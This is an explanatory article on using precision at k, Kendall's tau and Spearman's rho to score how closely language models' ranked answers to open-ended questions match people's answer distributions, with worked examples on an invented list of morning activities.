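# Precision at k and rank correlation as scores for how well language models' open-ended answers match people's

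## What does it mean for a model's ranked answers to match people's?

Precision at k and rank correlation are scores that compare one ranked list with another. Researchers use them to measure how closely a language model's answers to open-ended questions match people's. Precision at 5, for example, is the share of the model's first five answers that are also among people's five most common, in any order. Rank correlation, usually Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho, measures how similar the order of the answers is. The same list can score high on one and low on the other, partly because of where the model's and people's lists come from.

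### Questions with many acceptable answers

An open-ended question is one that people answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Too Open for Opinion?*, take this definition from survey researchers, who value such questions because they bring up answers the researchers hadn't thought to offer. Work on language models has mostly used fixed options, which are much easier to score. Of 53 studies that used models to simulate people, Ma and colleagues found 11 that included any free text and only 4 that relied mainly on it.

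Many open-ended questions have several good answers. Asked why someone would boil water, most people would say to make tea or to cook, but Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Every Answer Matters* that where clean water is scarce, the purpose may be to kill germs. An answer key with only one of these three answers would count the other two as mistakes.

A model's score also depends on whose answers make up the key. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) had 2,046 people judge thousands of supposedly common-sense statements. Of the 21 people who saw "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed with it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a model that does well on a conventional common-sense test resembles the person who wrote the test and might look foolish to somebody else, so they compare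 models with the judgments of a population instead. Their statements call for a yes or a no. For an open-ended question, the equivalent comparison is with the human answer distribution, the share of respondents who gave each answer.

A model's answer can match one group of people's answers but not another's, so its score depends on which group is chosen. In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people in 16 countries and regions the same everyday questions, such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack. Answers from Indonesia and from West Java, one of its provinces, were among the most similar, while those from northern Nigeria and Greece were among the least. In an older survey of American students, 66% named the United States first when asked for a country. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked language models for a country, and only two of 820 answers were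 the United States. That is a bad result if the models should resemble American students, but it may not be a fault if they should resemble people in general.

### From raw answers to a ranking

People can word the same answer differently, so someone has to decide which responses give the same answer before counting them. Survey researchers call this coding, and each resulting group of responses is an answer category. For instance, Myung and colleagues had local reviewers merge "go to bed" with "sleep" so that votes for both were counted together.

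The rules for merging answers are partly subjective. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, which extends the same dataset to more than 30 pairs of language and culture, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) merged "apple" with "apples" but kept "fruit" separate from "mango". They removed answers that didn't fit the question, such as "noodles" for a question about fruit. If they had merged "mango" into "fruit", the combined category would have risen in the ranking even though no one had answered differently. Automating the work does not remove this problem. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tested language models as coders of German survey answers. The share of answers the models assigned to each category was close to the human coders' share for a few categories and far too low for others.

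Once the categories are settled, ranking them only requires counting the answers in each and sorting by count. Suppose 100 people each name one thing that people do before leaving the house for work, and three models rank the same eight answer categories. *ProtoQA* (Boratko, Li and colleagues, 2020) put this question to 100 crowd workers, but the counts and models below are invented.

| Rank | People (number out of 100) | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
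|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shower (40) | shower | make coffee | shower |
| 2 | breakfast (25) | breakfast | find keys | breakfast |
| 3 | get dressed (12) | get dressed | get dressed | get dressed |
| 4 | find keys (9) | find keys | breakfast | feed the pet |
| 5 | make coffee (6) | make coffee | shower | say goodbye |
| 6 | feed the pet (4) | feed the pet | feed the pet | find keys |
| 7 | say goodbye (3) | say goodbye | say goodbye | make coffee |
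| 8 | pray (1) | pray | pray | pray |

The eight categories form the candidate set, meaning all the answers that a model can rank under a given score. The size of this set is m, so here m = 8. Giving every model the same eight categories is a simplification, because a real model answering freely will also produce answers that none of the 100 people gave.

Model 1 ranks the answers exactly as people do. Which of the other two is more like people depends on how the answers will be used. Model 2 lists people's five most common answers first, but in reverse order, so its top answer is one that only 6 people in 100 gave. Model 3 ranks the three most common answers correctly, then puts the pet and the goodbyes ahead of the keys and the coffee. Model 2 would be better for someone who wants five typical things to put in a story about a weekday morning, but Model 3 would be much better for someone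 who wants the single most likely answer.

### Three ways to get a ranking from a model

In a survey, each person gives an answer, and the researcher ranks the answers by how many people gave them. There is more than one way to get a ranked list from a model, and the resulting lists may differ.

One way to rank a model's answers is by their probability. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, and the researcher can sort the candidates by this number. Long answers tend to rank lower, because each additional token multiplies the total by a number below one. A common correction is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

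A harder problem is that the model gives each wording its own probability, while people's answers are counted by category. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a man who wants to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option on the list is "whirlpool bath", but much of the model's probability goes to "bathtub", which is not on the list, so another option, "puddle", may score higher. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this effect cannot change the top choice if all the unlisted wordings together have less probability than the gap between the best two options. The same holds for any two neighbours in a longer ranking, but the gaps near the bottom are usually small. In the invented example, feeding the pet and saying goodbye are one percentage point apart. Adding up the probabilities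 of all the wordings in a category solves the problem, provided that somebody has listed them.

A model's top-ranked answers can include what look like parts of words. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared people's completions of "He hated bees and feared encountering a ..." with the most likely next tokens in Pythia, a family of openly available models. People's top five were hive, swarm, bee, nest and wasp. The largest Pythia model they used had swarm, bee, "h", "was" and colony, where "h" and "was" may be the beginnings of "hive" and "wasp". The probabilities needed to rank a model's answers this way are often unavailable. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, regret that commercial services limit access to them.

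A researcher can also rank a model's answers using only its replies. The researcher asks the same question many times, sorts the replies into categories as with people's answers, and ranks the categories by count. Boratko and colleagues built rankings this way from 300 answers per question by GPT-2, an early model. This method is the closest to a survey, since each call to the model takes the place of a respondent.

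Ranking answers by how often a model gives them works badly with many newer models. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. They attribute much of this to the training that teaches a model to follow instructions, because models without that training came closer to the target, though they also did poorly. If all 200 calls return "shower", the other seven categories tie at zero and can't be ranked against each other.

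The remaining way to get a ranking is to ask for the whole list in a single call. A prompt can request the things people do before work, most common first, perhaps with a percentage for each. GPT-4o, which could only answer A, described the 70/30 split correctly when Jang and colleagues asked it to. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) had earlier reported a similar result with a biased coin. Even when the model was told how often the coin landed heads, its probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from that figure, though the percentages it stated were close. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports the same tendency on behavioural-science tasks, where most general-purpose models described the human distribution more accurately than they reproduced it in repeated sampling.

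### Why the three lists can differ

Sampling draws tokens according to their probabilities, so samples and probabilities ought to agree. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) finds almost no difference between the two for OLMo-7B, a small open model, over 100 runs per question, but it used fixed options, where the wording problem hardly arises. Services also interfere with sampling. Temperature controls how varied sampling is, and at zero the model should always pick its most likely token. Parikh requested zero from 105 models, but 47 of them kept varying their answers as before. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, so the answer depends on text the researcher may never see. Of 25 models whose reasoning Parikh could switch off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

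A written list also differs from a sample because the list describes people, whereas the sample is the model's own reply to the question, and nothing in how a model works forces the two to match. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026, *Speak vs. Know*) asked models to predict a group's opinions. On 37% of questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the answer with the highest probability. Training can narrow the gap. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), a model trained to sample from the distributions it stated came closer to its targets on opinion questions than any prompting method did.

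The evidence that a model's written list gives better rankings than its next-word probabilities is weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues also checked how near each top answer came to the answer most people chose, on a scale where 1 is an exact match. Both methods scored between about 0.75 and 0.81, and neither won for all three models. The stated percentages were better in how widely they spread over the options, which a ranking ignores. These were multiple-choice opinion surveys, and open-ended questions may behave differently. Hu and Levy found the reverse for knowledge of language itself, where asking a model for its judgment gave worse results than reading its probabilities. The two findings may be compatible, because next-word probabilities reflect knowledge of grammar quite directly, while texts describe the habits of a group of people.

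### Three claims a study may make

Suppose a study reports that a model's answers match people's. It may mean that the model knows the common answers, that it knows which of them are more common, or that it gives them as often as people do. ("Knows" is shorthand here: some prompt or measurement gets the information out of the model.)

A model that exactly matches the frequencies of people's answers, saying "shower" 40 times in 100, "breakfast" 25 times and so on, must also have the right order and the right top five. But a model can have the right order without the right frequencies. If Model 1, sampled 100 times, gave "shower" 72 times and the other answers 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 times, its ranking would be identical to people's, but it would be nearly useless as a stand-in for a survey. A model can also have the right top five with hardly any of the order, as Model 2 does.

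Something similar happens with real models. For 14 categories, such as fruits and trees, Parikh counted each model's most frequent answer as its vote and compared the votes with the American students' first answers. At least one student had also given the model's answer in 92% of the votes, but the models and students had the same most popular answer in only 5 categories. The models' most popular answer took 75% of their votes, while the students' took 34% of theirs. The comparison is rough because the students were listing as many examples as they could, around 2004, and the figures describe a group of models rather than any single one.

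How much each claim matters depends on the purpose. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) treats presenting the whole range of reasonable answers and matching a target population's distribution as separate goals, and a model could reach one without the other. A brainstorming tool needs the range, but a simulated survey needs the frequencies, which is why Cheng and colleagues compare shares and consider a ranking too coarse. The lists in the table don't include the models' shares, so we can't tell how often even Model 1, which ranks the answers perfectly, would say "shower".

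## How are precision at 5, Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho calculated?

The invented lists of eight morning activities are short enough to score by hand, starting with precision at 5.

### Precision, recall and hits at k

Precision at k (P@k) is the number of the model's first k answers that belong to a reference set, divided by k. In the morning example, the reference set for P@5 is people's top five: the shower, breakfast, getting dressed, finding keys and making coffee. Model 2 lists these five first, in reverse order, so it scores 5/5, or 1.0. Model 3's first five include the pet and the goodbyes instead of the keys and the coffee, so it scores 3/5, or 0.6.

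Precision at k comes from research on search engines. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, part of a textbook, explains that people searching the web mostly care how many good results are on the first page or the first few pages. Precision at k measures this without needing a count of all the good results that exist. However, it is the least stable of the common search scores, and it averages badly over queries because a high score is easier to get when more documents are relevant. If only eight documents are relevant to a query, even a perfect search engine can't score above 0.4 at k = 20.

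Recall at k divides the same count by the size of the reference set, which gives the share of the reference answers that appear in the model's first k. Hit at k is 1 if the model's first k answers include at least one from the reference set, and 0 otherwise. If the reference set were only people's three most common answers, Models 2 and 3 would each have a P@5 of 0.6, a recall at 5 of 1.0 and a hit at 5 of 1, because both have all three answers in their first five places.

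When the reference set contains exactly k answers, precision and recall are equal, and search researchers call this value R-precision. P@5 against people's top five answers is an example, so a perfect model can score 1.0 whenever people gave at least five different answers.

Papers use these names loosely. "Top-5 accuracy" usually means hit at 5 but sometimes means precision at 5, and *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) reports a "P@k" that is really hit at k. That paper introduced LAMA, a test in which a model fills the gap in a sentence such as "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ...". The model scores 1 if the answer in the key is among its k most probable words. The key's only answer here was Uganda, which BERT-large ranked second, after India and ahead of Tanzania, China and Pakistan, so hit at 1 is 0 and hit at 5 is 1. But Kenya has diplomatic relations with all five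 countries, so P@5 against a complete key would be 1.0.

*Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) criticises LAMA for this reason, giving the example that birds have legs and eyes as well as wings. LAMA partly avoids the problem by removing other known correct answers from the candidates before ranking them, but it can't remove correct answers that nobody has listed.

The choice of k matters as much as the choice between precision and hits. In the table below, the reference set for each k is the k answers people gave most often.

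| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2's P@k | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Model 3's P@k | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Model 3 is ahead up to k = 3, the two models tie at 4, and Model 2 is ahead at 5 and 6. A researcher who tried several values of k and reported only one could make either model look better. The size of a gap can also change with k. On one set of questions in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, a dedicated question-answering system ranked the right answer first 37.5% of the time, compared with 17.4% for BERT-large. They ranked it in the top ten 63.5% and 57.1% of the time, respectively.

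### What a random order would score

Model 3's P@5 of 0.6 is slightly worse than chance. If the eight candidates are ordered randomly, each of the first five has a 5 in 8 chance of being one of people's top five answers, so the average score is 0.625. The lowest possible score is 0.4. Only three candidates are outside people's top five, so at least two of the model's first five must be in it.

There are 56 ways to choose five answers from eight. Ten of them score 0.4, 30 score 0.6, 15 score 0.8 and one scores 1.0. A random choice would therefore match or beat Model 3 (0.6) in 46 of the 56 cases, or 82% of the time, but would match Model 2 (1.0) in only one.

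If the reference set has k answers, a random ordering of m candidates has an average P@k of k/m. For P@5, this is 0.25 with 20 candidates, 0.05 with 100, and about 0.0002 if the model can use any word in a vocabulary of 21,000. A P@5 of 0.6 can therefore be poor or excellent, and readers can't tell which unless the study reports the number of candidates.

It is much easier to score well by luck on hit at k than on P@k. With eight candidates, every possible list has a hit at 5, so all lists get the same score. With 100 candidates, a random order has a 23% chance of at least one hit in its first five places, though its average P@5 is 5%.

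One way to adjust P@5 for chance is to subtract the average random score, then divide by the largest possible gain over that average. Model 2's score stays at 1.0, while Model 3's becomes (0.6 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about −0.07. The adjustment makes questions with different numbers of candidates easier to compare, but it doesn't help distinguish lists when nearly all of them score the same.

A chance level near zero can also make a model look better than it is. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* includes a baseline that ignores the subject of the sentence and ranks words by how often they are the right answer for that type of fact. On the largest set of facts, it put the right word first 22% of the time, compared with 32% for BERT-large. Both are thousands of times better than a random choice from the vocabulary, but comparing BERT-large with the baseline is far more informative. For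 open-ended questions, a similar baseline might list answers common across all the questions in a survey.

Models with different vocabularies also need a shared candidate set. ELMo, another model in the LAMA study, could choose from about 800,000 words and BERT from about 30,000. Ranking the right word first is harder when there are more candidates, so the study had every model rank only the roughly 21,000 words that all of them had in common.

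### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair of answers at a time. Kendall proposed it in *A new measure of rank correlation* (1938) as a coefficient that is easy to calculate and has a natural interpretation. Gustav Fechner had suggested a similar measure in 1897.

Take any two candidates, such as breakfast and finding keys. More people named breakfast. If the model also ranks breakfast higher, the pair is concordant, and if the model ranks the keys higher, the pair is discordant. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties,

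tau = (C − D) / (m(m − 1)/2)

The denominator is the total number of pairs, which is 28 for eight candidates. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and 0 on average for random rankings, whatever the number of candidates.

Model 2 reverses people's top five. Those five answers form 10 pairs, all of them reversed, so D is 10. The other 18 pairs are in the right order, because the top five still come before the pet, the goodbyes and the prayer, and those three are in people's order. Its tau is (18 − 10)/28, or 0.286. Model 3 moves the pet and the goodbyes ahead of the keys and the coffee, which reverses four pairs. Its tau is (24 − 4)/28, or 0.714, which is higher than Model 2's even though Model 2 has the higher P@5.

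The natural way to interpret tau is as a probability, as Urbano and Marrero (2017) explain in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*. For two answers picked at random, the chance that the model and people put them in the same order is (1 + tau)/2, which is 64% for Model 2 and 86% for Model 3. The number of discordant pairs is the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring answers that would turn the model's ranking into people's. It is ten for Model 2 and four for Model 3.

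Tau weights every pair equally. Swapping the shower (named by 40 people) with breakfast (25) lowers tau by 2/28, or about 0.07, and so does swapping the goodbyes (three) with the prayer (one). Researchers who care more about the top of the list can use a weighted version of tau, such as the AP correlation in Urbano and Marrero's title, or rank-biased overlap, which also works for lists with different items.

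A model's tau can change greatly with the candidate set, even though the average for a random order is always 0. If a study ranked only people's five most common answers, Model 2's tau would fall from 0.286 to −1. Model 3's would rise to 1, because it puts those five answers in the same order as people do. All its discordant pairs involve the pet or the goodbyes, which would be left out.

### Spearman's rho

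Spearman's rho uses the distance between an answer's two ranks. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced it in 1904, in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things*. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient, also known as Pearson's, applied to ranks instead of raw values. When neither ranking has ties, there is a shortcut:

rho = 1 − 6S / (m(m² − 1))

Here S is the sum, over all the answers, of the squared difference between people's rank and the model's rank.

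| Answer | People's rank | Model 2's rank | Squared difference | Model 3's rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shower | 1 | 5 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| breakfast | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| get dressed | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| find keys | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| make coffee | 5 | 1 | 16 | 7 | 4 |
| feed the pet | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| say goodbye | 7 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| pray | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
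| Sum (S) | | | 40 | | 16 |

For eight candidates, m(m² − 1) is 504. Model 2's rho is 1 − 240/504, or 0.524, and Model 3's is 1 − 96/504, or 0.810. The constants in the formula only set the scale, so that opposite rankings, for which S is 168, score −1.

Like tau, rho is higher for Model 3's order, but it can fall further than tau when one answer is far out of place, because it squares the differences in rank. Suppose a model had people's ranking exactly right except that it moved praying from last place to first. This reverses seven of the 28 pairs, so tau is 0.5. The squared differences are 49 for praying and 1 for each of the seven answers that moved down a place, which add up to 56, so rho is only 0.333.

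Moving one answer by s places reverses s pairs but adds s² + s to the sum of squares. Doubling the distance doubles the loss in tau and at least triples the loss in rho. Rankings with the same tau can therefore have different rhos. Model 3 has four discordant pairs and a rho of 0.810. A model that swapped first with second, third with fourth, fifth with sixth and seventh with eighth would also have four, but a rho of 0.905. If the four discordant pairs came from moving a single answer four places, rho would be 0.762.

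Rho is exactly what tau would be if each pair counted in proportion to how many places apart its two answers are in people's ranking. This is because these distances, added up over the discordant pairs, always total half of S (20 for Model 2 and 8 for Model 3). For example, Model 2 puts coffee above the shower, which are four places apart in people's ranking. Rho counts that mistake four times as heavily as putting breakfast above the shower, which are one place apart, while tau counts the two mistakes equally.

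Rho penalizes large displacements more heavily than tau does, which is useful if a rare answer at the top of the list would be a serious problem for the product. If a large displacement more likely comes from an error in sorting answers into categories, tau is better because the error affects it less. Rho is usually farther from zero than tau, as it is for Models 2 and 3, so a rho of 0.5 in one study doesn't necessarily show better agreement than a tau of 0.4 in another.

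### Ties

Two answers tie when equally many people gave them or when the model gave them equal scores. Ties are common among rare answers, many of which only one or two people mention. Repeated sampling can produce even more ties, as it does with the model that replies "shower" in all 200 calls.

A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant. For this model the seven pairs that include the shower are concordant, and the other 21 are tied. Two versions of tau differ in what they do next. Tau-a divides by all 28 pairs, so the score is 7/28, or 0.25. Tau-b shrinks the denominator to allow for ties:

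tau-b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

N is the total number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two rankings. People's ranking has no tied pairs here and the model's has 21, so tau-b is 7/√(28 × 7), or 0.5, which is twice the tau-a for the same replies.

According to Urbano and Marrero, tau-a suits comparing an observer's ranking with a true order that has no ties, where the observer should have been able to tell every item apart, while tau-b suits comparing two observers' rankings when there is no true order. If an observer ties everything, tau-a is 0, but tau-b is undefined because there are no untied pairs.

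Tau-a is also the average tau over every way of breaking the observer's ties. In one of Urbano and Marrero's examples, an observer ties three of six items. The six possible orders of those three give tau values from 0.2 to 0.6, with an average of 0.4, which equals tau-a. The model that only answers "shower" therefore gets the score it would average by ranking the other seven activities at random.

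A survey doesn't fit either case neatly. Researchers often treat people's ranking as the standard for the model, which favours tau-a, but people's ranking can also have ties, and then tau-a can't reach 1 even if the model's ranking is identical. For a model that keeps repeating one answer, tau-a still seems fairer, because tau-b reduces the penalty for tying answers that people clearly separate. The standard function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns tau-b, so many papers that report just "Kendall's tau" have probably used that version, though it's worth checking.

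To calculate Spearman's rho, the researcher gives tied answers the average of the places they fill. The seven activities that the model never mentions tie for places 2 to 8, so each has rank 5. Rho is the ordinary correlation between these ranks and the ranks from people's answers, which is 0.577 here.

The shortcut formula gives a different result, 0.667, which is wrong because the formula assumes that each list uses every rank from 1 to 8 once. That would give both lists the same spread, but the model's list has ties, which pull its ranks towards the middle. The squared distances from the average rank add up to 42 for people's ranks and only 14 for the model's. The ordinary correlation divides by the actual spreads, while the shortcut uses 42 for both.

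This failure may explain a common belief that only tau can handle ties, though rho with average ranks handles them too. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) repeats the belief in a footnote, as its reason for using tau. The paper tested people and models on sentences that are easy to misread, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Ten people answered each question, so an item's accuracy could take only eleven values and many items tied. Tau was a reasonable choice for such data, but rho with average ranks would also have handled the ties.

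Statisticians dealt with ties in rho first. Urbano and Marrero trace the problem to Karl Pearson. They report that the statistician known as Student later studied how ties affect rho, and that Max Woodbury suggested an alternative. Kendall's *The treatment of ties in ranking problems* (1945) compared their approaches and explained when each is better. Woodbury's approach became tau-a and Student's became tau-b.

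Ties can also affect precision at 5 when they fall at the edge of the top five. If coffee and feeding the pet had five mentions each, either could be people's fifth most common answer. With coffee in the reference set, Model 2 scores 1.0 and Model 3 scores 0.6. With feeding the pet in the set instead, both score 0.8. A researcher could average the two results, which gives 0.9 for Model 2 and 0.7 for Model 3, or include both answers in the reference set, which raises the chance level from 0.625 to 0.75. A sorting program might break the tie alphabetically, which is simple but arbitrary.

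Ties in the model's list can matter even more. The model that only answers "shower" fills just one of the five places. Counting the empty places as misses gives it a P@5 of 0.2. Filling them at random from the other seven activities gives it 0.66 on average, which is higher than Model 3's score. It would be odd to prefer this model to one that ranks people's top three correctly, so researchers who use P@5 with repeated sampling need to report how they filled the empty places.

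### How much can a short list show?

A high rank correlation on a short list can easily be luck. Five answers have only 120 possible orders, so a random order has a 1 in 120 chance of matching people's exactly. Five answers also form only 10 pairs, and each pair in the opposite order from people's lowers tau by 0.2, so tau can take only eleven values.

*Triangle of Mahonian numbers T(n,k)*, in the online encyclopedia of number sequences OEIS, lists how many orders have each number of reversed pairs. Of the 120 possible orders of five items, one has no reversed pairs, four have one and nine have two. So a random order has a tau of at least 0.8 in 5 cases out of 120, or 4%, and at least 0.6 in 14 cases, or 12%. A tau of 0.6 on a single five-answer question is therefore weak evidence that a model ranks answers as people do, though the same tau on a long list would be impressive.

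*Inversions*, a course handout from Michigan State University, shows how to get the counts for longer lists from those for shorter ones. Suppose an eighth item that belongs at the end is inserted into an order of seven. Putting it last adds no reversed pairs, putting it one place earlier adds one, and so on. An order of eight with exactly four reversed pairs must therefore come from an order of seven with between zero and four. There are 1, 6, 20, 49 and 98 orders of seven with zero, one, two, three and four reversed pairs respectively, so 174 orders of eight have exactly four.

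Model 3 has four discordant pairs. Of the 40,320 possible orders of eight answers, 285 have four or fewer, so a random order would do at least as well as Model 3's about 0.7% of the time. Model 2 has ten discordant pairs, and 8,039 orders (20%) have ten or fewer, so its tau could easily be luck. A random order would match Model 2's perfect P@5 only 1 time in 56.

For longer lists, nobody needs to count orders. Kendall found in 1938 that the distribution of tau quickly approaches a normal curve as the number of items grows. If every order is equally likely and there are no ties, both tau and rho average 0, and their variances are:

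- 2(2m + 5) / (9m(m − 1)) for tau
- 1 / (m − 1) for rho

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far random scores typically fall from 0. For tau with eight candidates it is 0.29, so Model 2 is about one standard deviation above chance and Model 3 is about two and a half above. The table shows how the number of candidates affects the scores a random order would get.

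| Candidates (m) | Average P@5 | Lowest possible P@5 | Standard deviation of tau | Standard deviation of rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.625 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Rho varies more by chance around 0 than tau does at every list length. On long lists its standard deviation is about one and a half times as large, so a rho of 0.3 is roughly as surprising as a tau of 0.2. Ties also change the probabilities. Sillitto (1947), in *The Distribution of Kendall Tau-Coefficient of Rank Correlation in Rankings Containing Ties*, calculated exact probabilities for tau with up to ten items when one of the rankings has tied pairs or triplets.

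The length of the list can also explain an apparent disagreement between tau and rho. Amouyal and colleagues found that larger models had a higher tau with people, while rho was high for all models and hardly changed with size. But they calculated tau over all their individual items and rho over the average accuracies for just six types of sentence. Once a model has those six averages in roughly the right order, its rho can't rise much. As they recognise, the larger models were better at telling apart items of the same type, and those differences don't show up in the averages. They would probably have seen much the same contrast if they had used rho for both comparisons.

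Rank correlations on short lists become informative when there are many lists. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared models' probabilities for the wrong options in multiple-choice questions with how often students chose them. Each question had three wrong options, which have only six possible orders, so a random ranking is perfect one time in six and the result on a single question means almost nothing. Over 3,202 questions, Qwen-14B had a rho of 0.348 and a tau of 0.319 when it chose among lettered options. If the questions are independent and ties are rare, the average tau of random rankings over that many questions would have a standard deviation of only about 0.01. Chance therefore doesn't explain Qwen-14B's agreement with students, though the agreement was modest.

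A model can beat a random order and still rank most answers poorly. Suppose a model put the most common answer first for every question and ranked the other seven candidates at random. Its tau would average 0.25, and over 100 questions that average would be more than eight standard deviations above chance.

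## How far can the two kinds of score disagree about the same list?

Model 2 has a higher P@5 than Model 3 (1.0 versus 0.6) but a lower tau (0.286 versus 0.714). The scores can disagree even more when there are more candidates. A model that ranks fifty answers can have a perfect P@5 and a tau of −0.63, or a P@5 of 0 and a tau of 0.96.

The two kinds of score can disagree because P@5 depends only on which answers are in the first five places, while tau and rho give every part of the list the same weight. *Testing Interestingness Measures in Practice* (2016), a study of buying patterns, places them at "two different extremes". Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany (2012), in *Ranking Under Uncertainty*, add that the values of the two kinds of score aren't comparable, so a P@5 of 0.6 and a tau of 0.7 don't differ by 0.1 in any useful sense. The scores clearly disagree when one is near its maximum and the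 other is near or below chance, or when they put two models in opposite orders.

The limits below come from counting pairs of candidates. They assume that people and the model rank the same m candidates without ties, and that the reference set is people's top k.

### The highest correlation that a given P@k allows

Model 3's top five includes the pet and the goodbyes instead of the keys and the coffee, which people rank higher. Each of the two missing answers therefore forms a discordant pair with each of the two replacements, and these four pairs are the model's only discordant ones.

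The same argument works for any list. Suppose j of people's top k answers are missing from the model's top k. Then P@k is 1 − j/k.

1. The model's top k then has j places for replacements, which come from outside people's top k. (There must be at least j such answers, so m is at least k + j.)
2. People rank every missing answer above every replacement, because the missing answers are in people's top k and the replacements aren't.
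3. The model ranks every replacement above every missing answer, because the replacements are in its top k and the missing answers aren't.
4. Each of the j missing answers therefore forms a discordant pair with each of the j replacements, which makes at least j² discordant pairs.

Every discordant pair lowers tau by 2 divided by the number of pairs, m(m − 1)/2, so

tau ≤ 1 − 4j²/(m(m − 1))

For Model 3, j is 2 and m is 8, so the highest tau that a ranking of these eight answers can have with a P@5 of 0.6 is 1 − 16/56, or 0.714. Model 3 reaches this limit because it puts no more pairs in the wrong order than that P@5 requires.

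The limit for rho takes one more step. Rho counts each discordant pair in proportion to how far apart its two answers are in people's ranking, and these distances add up to half of S. The distances between missing answers and replacements are smallest when the missing answers are the last j of people's top k and the replacements are the next j. The two groups are then j places apart on average, so their j² pairs contribute at least j³. S is therefore at least 2j³, and

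rho ≤ 1 − 12j³/(m(m² − 1))

Model 3 reaches this limit too, at 0.810.

*Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) uses the central step of this proof to compare search engines when only their first results are known. If one engine's list includes page A but not page B, and the other's includes B but not A, the engines must disagree about the order of A and B, even though the missing pages' exact ranks are unknown.

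The same limit also gives the lowest possible P@k for a given number of discordant pairs. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025), which studies rankings of training examples by their value to a model, gives the simpler guarantee that p swaps between neighbours can remove at most p items from the top k. Model 3 has four discordant pairs, so this guarantees a P@5 of at least 0.2. By the j² argument, four discordant pairs can remove at most two answers, so P@5 must be at least 0.6, which is Model 3's actual score.

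### The lowest correlation that a given P@k allows

If P@k is 1, the model ranks people's top k answers above the other m − k answers, so the k(m − k) pairs with one answer from each group are all concordant. All the remaining pairs can be discordant, because the model can reverse the order within each group.

With eight candidates, such a model would list coffee, keys, getting dressed, breakfast, shower, praying, goodbyes and pet. This ranking has 15 concordant pairs and 13 discordant ones, so its tau is 2/28, or 0.07, despite the perfect P@5. With fifty candidates, 225 pairs are concordant and 1,000 are discordant, so tau is −0.63 and rho is −0.46.

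When P@k is below 1, even fewer pairs are safe. The only ones sure to be concordant combine an answer that is in both top k lists with an answer that is in neither. There are (k − j)(m − k − j) of them, so

tau ≥ 4(k − j)(m − k − j)/(m(m − 1)) − 1

Together, the two limits on tau give the range that is possible for each value of P@5.

| P@5 | Possible tau with 8 candidates | Possible tau with 50 candidates |
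|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.07 to 1 | −0.63 to 1 |
| 0.8 | −0.43 to 0.93 | −0.71 to 0.998 |
| 0.6 | −0.79 to 0.71 | −0.79 to 0.99 |
| 0.4 | −1 to 0.36 | −0.86 to 0.99 |
| 0.2 | (impossible) | −0.93 to 0.97 |
| 0 | (impossible) | −1 to 0.96 |

With eight candidates, P@5 restricts tau. A model with a perfect P@5 can't have a negative tau, and a model with the lowest possible P@5 can't have a tau above 0.36. With fifty candidates, P@5 hardly restricts tau.

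A model gets the highest tau in the bottom row if it swaps people's top five answers with their next five, keeps the order within each five, and ranks the rest as people do. None of its first five answers is then among people's first five, but only 25 of the 1,225 pairs are discordant, so tau is 0.96. Ten answers are each five places from where they should be, so S is 250 and rho is 0.99.

Two rankings of 33 or more candidates can have a tau above 0.9 and no top-five answers in common. Search researchers often treat rankings with a tau of at least 0.9 as effectively equivalent, according to *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008), but that rule is unsafe for anyone who cares about the top five.

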